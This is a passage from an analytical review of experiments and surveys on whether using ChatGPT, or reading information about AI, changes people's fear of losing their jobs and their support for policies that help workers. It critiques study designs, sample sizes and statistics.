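Haslberger and colleagues offer two explanations for the lack of change on average. People may have found ChatGPT so useful that they expected to benefit from it and didn't consider that it might replace them. Or they may have found it too weak to threaten anyone's job. The researchers prefer the first explanation because the vast majority of users rated ChatGPT as useful or very useful.

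That is only moderate evidence, because a tool can be very useful without being able to do a whole job. Spellcheckers are useful, for example, but few editors fear them. Participants' own written comments suggest that some of them saw ChatGPT similarly.

At the end of the survey, the researchers asked what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. They used a topic model to estimate how much of each answer concerned the limitations of current AI, ethics and safety, or job losses and how to deal with them. Limitations made up 42% of the average answer and job losses 33%. Among people who had used ChatGPT, the share about limitations was 1.4 percentage points higher and the share about job losses was 1.3 points lower. One participant wrote that such programs could be used "to great effect as a tool" but were not ready to simply replace human labour.

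These differences are small, and the researchers' data cleaning might account for them. They removed 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group using it. This was sensible, but it removed about 7% of that group, and people who let a chatbot answer a survey question may be unusually impressed by chatbots. If they had written their own answers and devoted 20 percentage points less of them to limitations than other users did, including them would have lowered the group's average by about 1.4 points (0.07 × 20), eliminating the difference between the groups.

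The explanations differ in what might make people worry later. People who thought ChatGPT was weak might worry when they try a better model, while those who liked it without thinking about being replaced might worry when their employer starts talking about cutting staff.

### More support for helping workers

People who used ChatGPT were also more supportive of government help for workers. Support rose most clearly for offering training to anyone who wants to improve their skills, and less clearly for guaranteed jobs and for a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed. Users also placed themselves further to the left politically.

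Haslberger and colleagues call this a sociotropic response, meaning one driven by concern for other people or society as a whole. On this account, participants felt safe themselves but thought AI might harm others, so using ChatGPT could have raised their fears about jobs across society without affecting their fears about their own. The experiment can't confirm this, because it did not ask whether AI would reduce the number of jobs, and users wrote slightly less about job losses than non-users. The researchers also did not register this explanation in advance, although they had registered their original predictions.

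Some of the results fit self-interest better, since people who feel less at risk have less use for unemployment benefits. Women became less worried about losing out to someone with better skills, and their support for these benefits fell by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Men, if anything, became slightly more worried, and their support rose by about the same amount.

A German experiment found no effect on support for redistribution. Manschein (2023), in *AI and the Future of Politics*, compared 199 people who chatted for three minutes with a program based on GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with 327 people who did not. The chat may have been too short to have an effect. The choice of questions may also matter, since they were about income gaps and the cost of social benefits to companies, whereas in Britain the strongest effect was on training.

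### How far the British result reaches

The median participant finished the British survey, including the questions, in about 28 minutes. In that time, people could learn that ChatGPT can improve an email, but not how an employer might use it. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) reports that the researchers caution that their results reflect AI as it was in mid-2023. They expect that people may feel more at risk as the technology improves and companies use it more widely.

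Because all participants had a ChatGPT account, even the comparison group knew something about the tool, which probably made the effects smaller. But only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, 23% never used it, and the results were similar when the researchers left out the frequent users. A bigger problem is that people who open an account within eight months of a chatbot's release may be unusually comfortable with new technology. An office worker who had deliberately avoided ChatGPT might have reacted quite differently.

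Few participants were worried about losing their jobs to begin with, a smaller share than in any country in an earlier international survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. If only one in ten people is worried, reassuring all of them would lower the figure by only 10 percentage points. Grouping the five possible answers into two also hid smaller changes, such as a move from "very unlikely" to "unlikely".

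Finally, the researchers measured attitudes immediately after the tasks and did not follow up. People who have just done well-paid work with an impressive new tool may feel differently about it two weeks later.

### A rise in worry that was gone in two weeks

Noy and Zhang did ask again in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. Between 27 January and 21 February 2023, they recruited 453 American college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each did two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and learned how to use it. The other half signed up for Overleaf, a document editor, so that both groups had to sign up for software.

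In the ChatGPT group, 80% chose to use it for the second task. The group took about 40% less time than the comparison group and produced work of 18% higher quality. Participants then answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| Attitude | Difference straight after the task | Difference two weeks and two months later |
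|---|---|---|
| Worry about AI replacing workers in their occupation | +0.27 | Gone |
| Optimism that AI may make those workers more productive | +0.38 | Gone |
| Optimism about future advances in AI overall | +0.21 | Gone |

If answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.27 means the average person in the ChatGPT group was more worried than about 61% of the comparison group. The first version of the paper, from March 2023, reports that ChatGPT raised both concern and excitement, while the final version says the increases were temporary.

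The gap in worry between the two groups could have closed because the ChatGPT group calmed down or because the comparison group became more worried, and only the first would be evidence that fear fades. For example, if worry straight after the task averaged 5.6 out of 10 in the ChatGPT group and 5.0 in the comparison group, the gap would close if both groups averaged 5.0 two weeks later, but also if both averaged 5.6. Noy and Zhang think the effects were a short-lived reaction to a first encounter with the technology, but they acknowledge in a note that growing public awareness of ChatGPT may have made the two groups equally familiar with it.

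The speed of the change slightly favours their interpretation. The two-week surveys were due by about 7 March, before GPT-4 was released, so if the comparison group caught up, it did so very quickly and without being alarmed by a new model.

The follow-ups say less about the effect of continued use. After two weeks, 34% of the ChatGPT group and 18% of the comparison group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week. During the experiment, the difference in use had been at least 60 points, and it had produced a difference in worry of 0.27 standard deviations. If worry rises in proportion to use, a 16-point difference would produce:

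0.27 × 16/60 = 0.07 standard deviations

Only about 417 people answered the two-week survey, too few to reliably detect such a small effect. Regular use could therefore have kept some people worried without the researchers noticing.

Participants discovered some of ChatGPT's limits. Straight after the experiment, people who had used it rated its usefulness at 4.4 out of 5. Two weeks later, people using it in their real jobs rated it 3.66. About a third of non-users said it was not useful in their work, mostly because it lacked information about their company's products or customers. Learning these limits might calm people down, but it could equally explain why excitement disappeared.

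### Why worry rose in only one experiment

About two-thirds of the American participants who received ChatGPT had never used it before, so they had more to be surprised by than the British account holders. They also saw it do their own kind of work with little help. A third of those given ChatGPT submitted its first draft unedited, and most of those who edited it made only superficial changes.

The questions differed too. The Americans said how worried they were about workers in their occupation, which falls between fear for their own jobs and fear for jobs across society. A marketer might expect ChatGPT to replace other marketers but still expect to keep her own job. A ten-point scale also picks up small changes in worry that would not show up in a count of people who think job loss is likely.

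### Liking a tool and feeling safe from it

In both experiments, using ChatGPT made people more favourable to AI but did not reduce their average fear for jobs. Liking a tool is separate from feeling safe from it, and the same discovery can make someone like the tool more and feel less safe.

In Noy and Zhang's experiment, the ChatGPT group took an average of 17 minutes on the second task, and the other group took 27. That gives a grant writer a good reason to like ChatGPT, but if all her work speeds up that much, six or seven grant writers can do the work of ten. Whether she should worry depends on whether clients will want more applications once they are cheaper, and she can't learn that by using ChatGPT. Noy and Zhang think demand for programming could grow enough to increase employment, but they are less sure about advertising.

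Researchers can easily conflate different fears about AI. In the working paper, Haslberger and colleagues conclude that first-hand experience of AI tends to "dispel fears". Participants did become less afraid that AI threatens humanity, but their fear of losing their own jobs did not change on average.

People can be both enthusiastic and worried about AI chatbots. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% felt worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% must have felt both.

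### Longer use

Later experiments have given people AI for much longer than half an hour, but researchers designed them to answer other questions. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes a six-month trial in which half of 7,137 office workers received Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for emails, documents and meetings. The researchers used data from Microsoft's software to track what people did, but that data can't be used to tell whether anyone felt at risk. If researchers also surveyed workers about job fear in a trial like this, they could test whether frequent use causes the greater fear that Gallup found among frequent users.

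Because companies could buy only a few Copilot licences at first, the typical participant had just one close colleague with access. These workers might feel safe because they are ahead of their colleagues, and that advantage would disappear once everybody had the tool.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had people talk to an AI for 28 days. The share who would rather discuss personal issues with an AI than with a human rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The rise was concentrated among people assigned personal or open-ended conversations, with little sign of it among those assigned impersonal subjects. A month of use can therefore change attitudes, but mainly towards the kind of use people have tried. Someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may learn little that affects her fear of losing her job.

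*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* followed its 114 participants for longer. Between the last two rounds, their average score for negative attitudes to AI fell from 3.54 to 3.17, and only 18% became more negative. The study had no random assignment or comparison group, so it doesn't show whether using AI caused the fall.

Two newer projects come closer to testing whether experience changes job fear. In *Skills, Mindsets, and AI*, a registered trial, researchers give American workers a writing task and vary what they tell them about permission to use AI. The researchers will measure the workers' attitudes in a follow-up about a month later, but they will also give some of them new training during that follow-up, which could obscure any lasting effect of the original task.

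In *How do people reason about social protection in the age of AI?*, Haslberger plans a study of 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. Participants will do a task and then watch a demonstration of AI as either a co-worker or a competitor. They will also see an optimistic or pessimistic expert forecast, so some will have a reassuring experience and then hear an alarming prediction. The main aim is to find out whether the experience or the forecast has more influence on their views about social policy.

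## Experiments that tell people what AI can do

Researchers can show thousands of people a paragraph about AI in a few minutes, so information experiments are often much larger than experiments in which people use AI. The effect depends on what the text says. Gloomy statements about AI and work tend to raise job fear, and evidence that automation has not reduced total employment lowers it a little. Predicting an earlier breakthrough hardly changes that fear.

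### People who read the same text and moved apart

In December 2006, Braman and colleagues tested the familiarity hypothesis with an information experiment on nanotechnology. Its paragraph on benefits mentioned food containers that kill bacteria, better sunscreens and new treatments for disease. Its paragraph on risks mentioned materials that might harm people who breathe them in and invisible monitoring devices that might threaten privacy. Reading both barely changed the average opinion, but it moved the opinions of people with different values apart. The table gives average scores out of 4, where a higher score means people saw more benefit.

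| | Read a short description only | Also read about benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| People new to nanotechnology | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| People already familiar with it | 3.23 | 3.11 |

Hierarchical individualists value authority and free enterprise, while egalitarian communitarians value equality and solidarity. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) describes the people who saw mostly benefits as having pro-commerce values. Braman and colleagues use the term "cultural cognition" to mean that people more readily believe something is safe if it fits their idea of a good society. For example, someone who distrusts big business may remember that some nanotechnology materials are harmful and forget that the technology is used in sunscreen.

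People new to the subject didn't change their opinions at all. If the familiarity hypothesis were right, they should have moved towards the opinion of those who already knew about it.

The evidence that people divided according to their values is weaker. Probably only around 100 people in each of the two value groups read the extra paragraphs. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach statistical significance more easily.

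Values also seem to explain little about who had already learned about nanotechnology. In the researchers' model, an otherwise average white person had a 15% chance of having heard some or a lot about it if they were a communitarian, and an 18% chance if they were an individualist. For an individualist with a doctorate, the chance was 41% for a woman and 63% for a man.

### Dates and percentages

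Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people fear AI more when its effects seem closer. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports that people who read any of the forecasts were, as a group, more concerned about technological unemployment than people who read none. UC Merced describes the increase as modest and says only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest that people may have found that forecast more believable. Earlier dates generally did not make people more concerned, and no forecast changed their support for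 retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

That doesn't establish that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast did. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and chance alone could produce a difference of up to 0.11 standard deviations between two of them. Two forecasts could therefore have almost the same effect even if only one reached statistical significance. It is also hard to see why the 2060 forecast would alarm many workers about their own jobs, since a nurse who read it at 50 will have retired long before then.

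Percentages have a clearer effect on what people expect. For *Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (2025), Aoki, Park and colleagues collected 4,144 responses from full-time employees in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. One group read that a well-known study estimated that generative AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and another group read the same sentence with 47%. Before and after reading it, participants estimated the share of jobs that AI would replace within 1, 5 and 10 years.

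In both countries, people revised their estimates. Aoki and colleagues found the changes consistent with Bayesian updating, in which people combine what they already thought with the new information. A simple version is:

new estimate = old estimate + w × (figure shown − old estimate)

Here w is the weight a person gives to the new figure, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (accepting it completely). If w is 0.3, someone who had expected AI to replace 10% of jobs would raise their estimate to about 21% after reading an estimate of 47%. Someone who had expected 60% would lower theirs to about 56%, so the same figure could alarm one reader and reassure another.

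Both figures came from estimates of the share of jobs *exposed* to automation. The researchers wrote "replaced" instead because they thought "exposed" was ambiguous, which made the sentence clearer but more alarming than the original research. The 47% figure comes from a 2017 study of automation by computers, years before ChatGPT's release.

### Evidence that jobs survive

The clearest case of information reducing fears about jobs also predates ChatGPT. In early 2019, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany for *The End of Work Feels Near* (2024). More than half of those who received no information expected digital technologies to increase unemployment.

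One randomly chosen group read that new technologies don't necessarily reduce employment, because they can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study of industrial robots in 17 countries, which found that total hours worked had stayed the same. This group's concern about rising unemployment was 0.15 standard deviations lower than that of a comparison group that read nothing. If answers follow a bell curve, about 56% of the comparison group was more concerned than the average person in this group.

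That is a small change, but the groups in Menon and Zhang's experiment were large enough that a similar change would probably have shown up. People seem to respond more to evidence about what happened to jobs than to a different prediction of when the same threat will arrive.

Another group read a less comforting finding from the same robot study: more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones. This had little effect, probably because around 90% of people already expected automation to affect workers unequally. The full study includes both findings, so it might not reassure workers without qualifications.

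The good news reduced concern about unemployment mainly among people who had been pessimistic about technology. People's concern about their own prospects shifted more among the less pessimistic. This limits what a public information campaign could achieve, because the people most worried about the economy might accept the evidence and remain just as worried about themselves.

Arntz and colleagues caution that the effects of systems like ChatGPT remain largely unknown despite studies of past automation. People might also give the robot study less weight now than in 2019, because AI systems can do many office tasks that industrial robots could not.

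### Speeches and stories

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in late 2024 that randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three fictional political statements about AI and automation, or none. The optimistic statement promised new jobs and higher productivity, while the pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs and worse working conditions. The balanced one combined points from both and said the future was uncertain.

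Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave their reasons in writing. The table shows the percentage-point difference between each group and people who read no statement.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned concern about job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |

Hearing both sides made people more likely to mention job losses, and the pessimistic statement had about four times as much effect as the optimistic one. This is a little surprising, because 66% of those who read no statement already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Arntz and colleagues had found the reverse, that unexpected good news changed people's views while the bad news they expected had little effect.

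This may be because the studies asked different questions. Arntz and colleagues asked people what they expected to happen to unemployment, whereas Battiston and colleagues asked people to give reasons in their own words. People who have just read about job losses are quite likely to write about them, so the pessimistic statement may have reminded them of a fear they already had without making it stronger.

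The statements also brought people's views closer together, unlike the paragraphs about nanotechnology. People responded more to the statement, optimistic or pessimistic, that opposed their earlier view of the technology.

Participants could also support a petition on AI policy, which gave the researchers a rough test of how much people cared. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% of the sample signed on the petition website.

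*Understanding AI Anxiety in the Workplace* comes closer to measuring fear. In an experiment with 314 people, reading narratives in which AI had control over humans increased anxiety about AI replacing people at work. The size of the increase depended on how useful people thought AI was, but not on how easy they thought it was to use. If people find AI easy to use mainly because they have practiced with it, then familiarity with AI did not protect them from the effect. A survey of another 1,189 people found the same link between seeing AI as controlling humans and anxiety about replacement, although in the survey the anxiety could have come first.

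### News of AI advances

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment conducted in March and April 2024 with a nationally representative sample of 1,491 Americans. Some participants read about three AI advances: the language abilities of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images, and chatbots that act as romantic partners. As in many news reports, the descriptions did not say what these advances would mean for jobs. The other participants read about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating that did not involve AI.

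People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields. The gap was smallest in medicine, where mistakes would matter most, and largest in personal relationships. For the language models, fear seemed to account for more of the gap than excitement, understanding or expected benefits to society. In medicine, excitement accounted for the most.

The experiment doesn't show whether the news raised or lowered people's fear of AI, because the comparison group did not rate their trust in AI. Reading about GPT-4 might have increased trust in language models and still left it below trust in ordinary linguistics research. A third group that rated AI without reading any news would have settled this.

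### An algorithm as boss

A field experiment that began in February 2023 compared experience directly with information. Researchers recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid jobs, and surveyed them three times. Of the 2,375 workers they invited to do a further task, 1,502 completed the final survey.

The further task came in two versions, one paying $3 and the other $1. Some workers were told that an algorithm had decided which version suited them, and others that a staff member had decided. In fact, everyone did the same work, reading eight short comments by experts and rating their tone. Some workers read comments mainly about AI's benefits, some read comments mainly about its dangers, and the rest read about fashion. Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer asked them whether algorithms should replace human officials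 in decisions about things like police patrols, food stamps and parole.

Having an algorithm as a boss did not change these opinions, even among workers it had rejected for the better-paid task. But workers with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied and put less effort into the job.

People's opinions shifted in the direction of the comments they read. For example, support for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building rose 12 percentage points among people who read about AI's benefits and fell 8 points among those who read about its dangers. Opinions on parole hardly changed. Overall, the positive comments had more effect than the negative ones, unlike the political statements in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues.

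Even workers who had been sceptical of AI viewed it more favourably after reading about its benefits. The researchers suggest that people were open to persuasion because AI had not yet become a partisan issue. That can't be the whole explanation, since nanotechnology was hardly a partisan issue in 2006 either. The texts may matter more, because readers of the nanotechnology paragraphs could choose between benefits and risks, while seven of the eight comments about AI took the same side.

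The comparison with experience was not quite fair, because the comments, like the later questions, were about AI's role in society. A worker who loses a $2 bonus to an algorithm learns little about whether algorithms should decide on parole. Being judged by an algorithm also differs from using a chatbot, which did improve opinions of AI in the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues.

The comments about AI's dangers described some of its flaws, such as racial bias, but the final survey did not measure fear about jobs. None of the other experiments described here told people what AI gets wrong and then asked whether they feared for their jobs, even though people usually expect fear to fade as the public learns about AI's flaws.

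### Changing a belief without changing a worry

People can accept a new fact about AI without feeling differently about it. Zhang found an early sign of this in three experiments on workplace automation, which she later published in 2022. The information she gave people changed their beliefs about automation (Golin and Rauh, *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, 2022). But she concluded that it did not make them less opposed to globalisation or more supportive of policies to prepare workers (Berkman Klein Center, *No rage against machines*, 2019). People also kept their views on immigration and trade after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs (Axios, *Automation, immigration and fear*, 2019).

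Policy views are a poor measure of worry, because a frightened worker may doubt that the government can help. Still, the results show that people can learn something important about automation without changing many of their other views.

The same change of belief can also lead to different reactions. In the experiment by Aoki and colleagues, Japanese workers who came to expect more job replacement became more willing to use generative AI at work. American workers did not, and they expected weaker demand for labour in the short term and thought their own jobs would require less skill. The researchers note that some studies found robots increased employment in Japan but replaced workers in the United States, which may have influenced what people in each country expected from AI. Japanese workers may therefore have taken a higher estimate of job replacement as a reason to learn the tool, while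 American workers may have seen it more as a threat.

Golin and Rauh asked 4,284 Americans in the labour force how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within 10 years, or not to find one if they were unemployed. The average answer was 35%. Half of the participants then read an average estimate of the risk for people in their occupation, which was higher than some of them had expected and lower than others had expected.

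The estimates were averages of what other workers had guessed in a 2020 survey. Some participants read that the estimates came from people in similar jobs, and others read that they came from a study by expert economists at the University of Oxford. The supposed source made little difference to how people responded.

Workers who received bad news (a figure 50 to 100 percentage points above their own estimate) wanted an average income tax rate about 4 percentage points higher and a basic income about 2.2 times as large (an estimated effect of 0.77 on a natural-log scale). They also became more likely to say they would join a union, but not to say they would retrain or change occupation.

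Good news mostly had less effect, although it reduced support for publicly funded retraining and increased trust in politicians. People may be easier to alarm than to reassure. However, the workers who received good news had started out more afraid than others in their occupation, and they might have had good reasons that an average did not reflect. For example, a bookkeeper who knows that her firm is testing accounting software has little reason to be comforted by what bookkeepers elsewhere think.

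Arntz and colleagues avoid calling their results changes in anxiety because they think the word may be too strong for what their survey measured. They also found that people's concerns about total unemployment, inequality and their own prospects were only weakly related, so a change in one may not affect the others.

### How long the effects last

Most of these researchers measured people's reactions in the same survey that contained the text, so their results don't show whether the effects lasted.

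When Arntz and colleagues surveyed people again, those who had read the information had not returned to their earlier views. In the experiment with algorithmic bosses, the comments still affected opinions several days later, even though the new survey seemed unrelated to them. By contrast, the extra worry that Noy and Zhang found among new ChatGPT users was gone within two weeks.

A fact may stay with people longer than the surprise of trying a new tool. But these experiments measured different things, and only Noy and Zhang asked people how worried they were about AI replacing workers in their occupation. Outside an experiment, people also keep receiving new information. Someone who reads that robots have not reduced total employment may read a month later that a large company is replacing staff with AI.

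## Workers who use AI most report more fear

American surveys find that workers who use AI every day are more afraid than other workers. If learning calms people, daily users should be among the calmest, because they learn more about AI at work than anyone can from half an hour with a chatbot or a paragraph of text.

Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 Americans in six waves from December 2024 to March 2026, including about 7,500 who used generative AI at work. Those who used it at work put their chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't.

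Many workers in both groups saw almost no danger, with 53% of non-users and 40% of users putting the chance below 5%. The averages are much higher because some people gave very large numbers, including the one user in ten who answered more than 50%. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, surveyed 20,262 American workers in 2025, and most of them put the chance of AI or automation displacing their job within five years at 10% or less.

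The size of the gap between users and non-users is uncertain because the two figures may cover different periods. Hartley and colleagues didn't ask about job loss in the first wave, and in the next four they asked only people who used AI at work. The figure for non-users comes from March 2026 alone, while the figure for users may include answers from a year earlier, when fear was probably lower. In the *Worker survey* (2026) by the Boston Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, the share of workers concerned about losing their job to AI rose from 5% at the end of 2024 to just over 10% a year later. Among people with doctorates, it rose from zero to 14%. If worry rose similarly among AI users, the gap in March 2026 was wider than seven points.

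### Hours, occupations and tasks

Hartley and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, those who used it for ten more hours a week estimated the chance of job loss to be 3.2 points higher on average, after controlling for sex, race, age, education and broad occupational group.

This relationship is fairly weak. At this rate, the median user's five hours a week with AI would explain only 1.6 points of the seven-point gap between users and non-users. Unless the first few hours matter much more than later ones, most of the gap must come from other differences between the two groups.

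One such difference is occupation. Hartley and colleagues measure occupational exposure with a score from Eloundou and colleagues, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time without loss of quality. Workers in the more exposed half of occupations put their risk at 21% on average, compared with 16% in the less exposed half. Exposed workers also use AI more. But the score counts both tasks that AI could take over and tasks it would only speed up, so a high score doesn't mean a job is likely to disappear.

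Hartley and colleagues also asked users which tasks they used AI for. The table compares users whose fear was above the median with those whose fear was below it.

| Task | Used AI for it, high-fear users | Used AI for it, low-fear users |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design | 18.9% | 12.9% |
| Speaking | 13.4% | 8.7% |
| Equipment maintenance | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Mathematics | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Programming | 16.9% | 12.8% |
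| Critical thinking | 22.6% | 23.9% |
| Learning strategies | 17.3% | 21.3% |
| Writing | 33.9% | 48.5% |

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from these tasks whether AI can replace them. Someone who drafts emails with AI sees it speed up her work, while a programmer who watches it write working code sees it do the central part of his job.

The figures for individual occupations fit this explanation only loosely. Software developers who use AI at work put their risk at 26.4%, hardly above the average for all users. Administrative assistants and lawyers are both among the most likely to use AI for writing, but the assistants average 27.7% and the lawyers 10.9%. The survey included only 26 assistants and 69 lawyers, so these averages are rough. Still, they suggest that what people use AI for may matter less than how easily an employer could do without them.

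Careless answers could also account for some of the pattern in the table. Because so many users gave a figure below 5%, someone who typed a random number between 0 and 100 would usually land in the high-fear group. People who tick boxes at random also choose rare tasks too often and common ones too seldom, and the high-fear group differs from the low-fear group in the same way. Suppose a tenth of the high-fear group had a 15% chance of ticking any given task, and everyone else answered like the low-fear group. Then 45.2% of the high-fear group would report using AI for writing and 6.2% for equipment maintenance, which is about a quarter of the observed difference between the groups in each case. The survey included attention checks, which should have removed many careless people, so carelessness probably explains a small part of the pattern.

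### Other reasons why users might be more afraid

Fear could lead people to use AI. A copywriter who hears that her agency plans to cut staff may spend her evenings learning to use AI, hoping to keep her job. Some employers also push their staff to use AI, and a few consider AI use in performance reviews.

Hartley and colleagues recognise this problem when they study employment. They avoid comparing occupations by how much workers actually use AI, because firms in difficulty may tell staff to adopt it so that fewer people can do the same work. Workers at those firms also have good reason to fear for their jobs, so the same problem affects the link between use and fear.

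Heavy use may also be a sign that a job is already changing. If an insurer moves most of its claims processing to AI, the remaining staff will spend many hours using the software and worry about who will lose their job next. Their worry would come from what their employer is doing, and they might be just as worried if they never used the software. According to SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work*, Gallup found that 18% of all employees thought their job was likely to disappear within five years, compared with 23% of those whose employer had adopted AI.

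*The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026) finds that frequent AI users were between 3 and 12.9 percentage points more likely than other workers to think they would probably lose their job, depending on the statistical model. The gap was up to 9 points smaller among workers who felt strongly that their organisation cared about their wellbeing. Because Gallup's panel questions the same workers repeatedly, Makridis could also compare workers with themselves at different times. In the article about this research, he reports that the link between use and fear weakened with good management in those comparisons too, which a permanently gloomy personality can't explain.

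A worker's circumstances can still change as her use of AI changes. Makridis suggests that supportive managers help people see AI as making them more valuable. But companies that treat their staff well may also be less likely to replace them, so the workers who feel safe may be right.

Ford (2026), in *Substance or Spectacle*, asks whether using AI makes people apply a general worry to themselves. He considers three possibilities: users might find the threat easier to imagine, seize on AI's mistakes to reassure themselves, or go on believing that bad things happen mostly to other people. In data from 5,145 workers, those who expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general were more likely to expect a major impact on themselves, by about 39 percentage points among light users and 51 among heavy users. Ford takes this as support for the idea that users find the threat easier to imagine.

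The data are a poor fit for the question, though. Pew collected them in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so most of the AI that people were using "several times a day" must have been other software, such as film recommenders or spam filters. Pew also asked about a "major impact", which could be good, so a radiologist who expected AI to make her work more interesting would count as concerned in Ford's analysis.

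### A two-year fear and a one-year benchmark

To show how large the fear is, Hartley and colleagues compare it with people's chance of losing their job for any reason. In 2024, American workers put that chance at 13% over the next 12 months, and a government survey found that the actual rate was 16%. (The paper's introduction puts workers' own estimates at 16–18%.)

But the question about AI covers two years. If a worker has a 13% chance of losing her job in each year, her chance over two years is:

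1 − 0.87² = 24%

At the actual annual rate of 16%, the two-year risk of job loss from all causes is 29%, or somewhat less if the same people tend to lose their jobs repeatedly. The average worker's 20% estimate for AI alone is lower than that, but still a very large part of it. People may also give a higher number when a survey names one danger than if they had to divide their total risk among all possible causes.

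### Comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT

Hartley and colleagues then tested whether workers in exposed occupations had started losing their jobs. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how different groups change after an event. A simplified version of their equation is:

outcome = a + m + b × exposure × after

Here, a is the usual level in an occupation, m covers whatever happened to all occupations that month, and "after" is 0 through November 2022 and 1 from December. b measures how much more the outcome changed in exposed occupations. For example, if job postings fell by 15% for accountants and by 12% for roofers, the method would attribute the extra 3 points to accountants' greater exposure. This works only if postings for the two occupations would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT.

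The researchers converted exposure into predicted AI use to make the results easier to read. Occupations with 10 points more predicted use had 2.7% fewer job postings after ChatGPT's release than would otherwise be expected. The share of their workers who became unemployed each month was 0.14 percentage points higher, and the typical rate is about 1.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

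These results rule out a collapse, but they leave room for quite serious harm. The monthly increase in job loss could have been as large as 0.37 points. Over two years, that would add up to about 8.5% of workers losing a job:

1 − (1 − 0.0037)^24 = 0.085

Hartley and colleagues did find a clear effect on job postings when they used an exposure score from Anthropic. A 10-point rise in predicted use went with about 11% fewer postings. They distrust this result because the score relies on how people actually use AI, and troubled firms may use it more. The objection is reasonable, but actual use may also be a better guide to which work AI can do than a score that predates most of the tools. They conclude that the null results hold with an alternative exposure measure, which is true of layoffs but not of postings.

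*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) finds that prospects in these occupations were already getting worse before the chatbot's release. Researchers who simply compare conditions before and after the release could therefore attribute to AI a decline that began earlier. However, Hartley and colleagues found no such earlier divergence in job losses.

The data also end too soon to test most of the fears in the survey. The postings stop in February 2025 and the records of job losses in November 2025. Answers given in March 2026 cover the period up to March 2028, and even the earliest, from about March 2025, can't be fully checked until 2027.

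### Young workers who don't get hired

More recent payroll records show a problem that a survey about losing jobs would largely miss. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used data from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month through June 2026. Overall employment at these firms had grown about 6% since ChatGPT's release, and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

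Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three fifths. The exposed group was therefore 19% smaller than if it had grown at the same rate as the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers caused this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers already in exposed jobs left them at a lower rate than before. This helps explain how Hartley and colleagues could find no rise in layoffs even if AI was already reducing opportunities. They asked workers about losing a job, but much of the harm may fall on people who haven't been hired yet.

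Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations by how people use Claude in them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly handed over whole tasks, but not where they mostly worked through tasks with Claude. Hartley and colleagues draw a similar distinction between AI that does a worker's job and AI that helps with it.

The researchers don't claim to have proved that AI caused the decline. Young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, but the gap shrank to 9 points when the researchers accounted for how many people in each occupation had degrees. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates' prospects, or AI may have hurt them because so much graduate work is exposed to it. The decline is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

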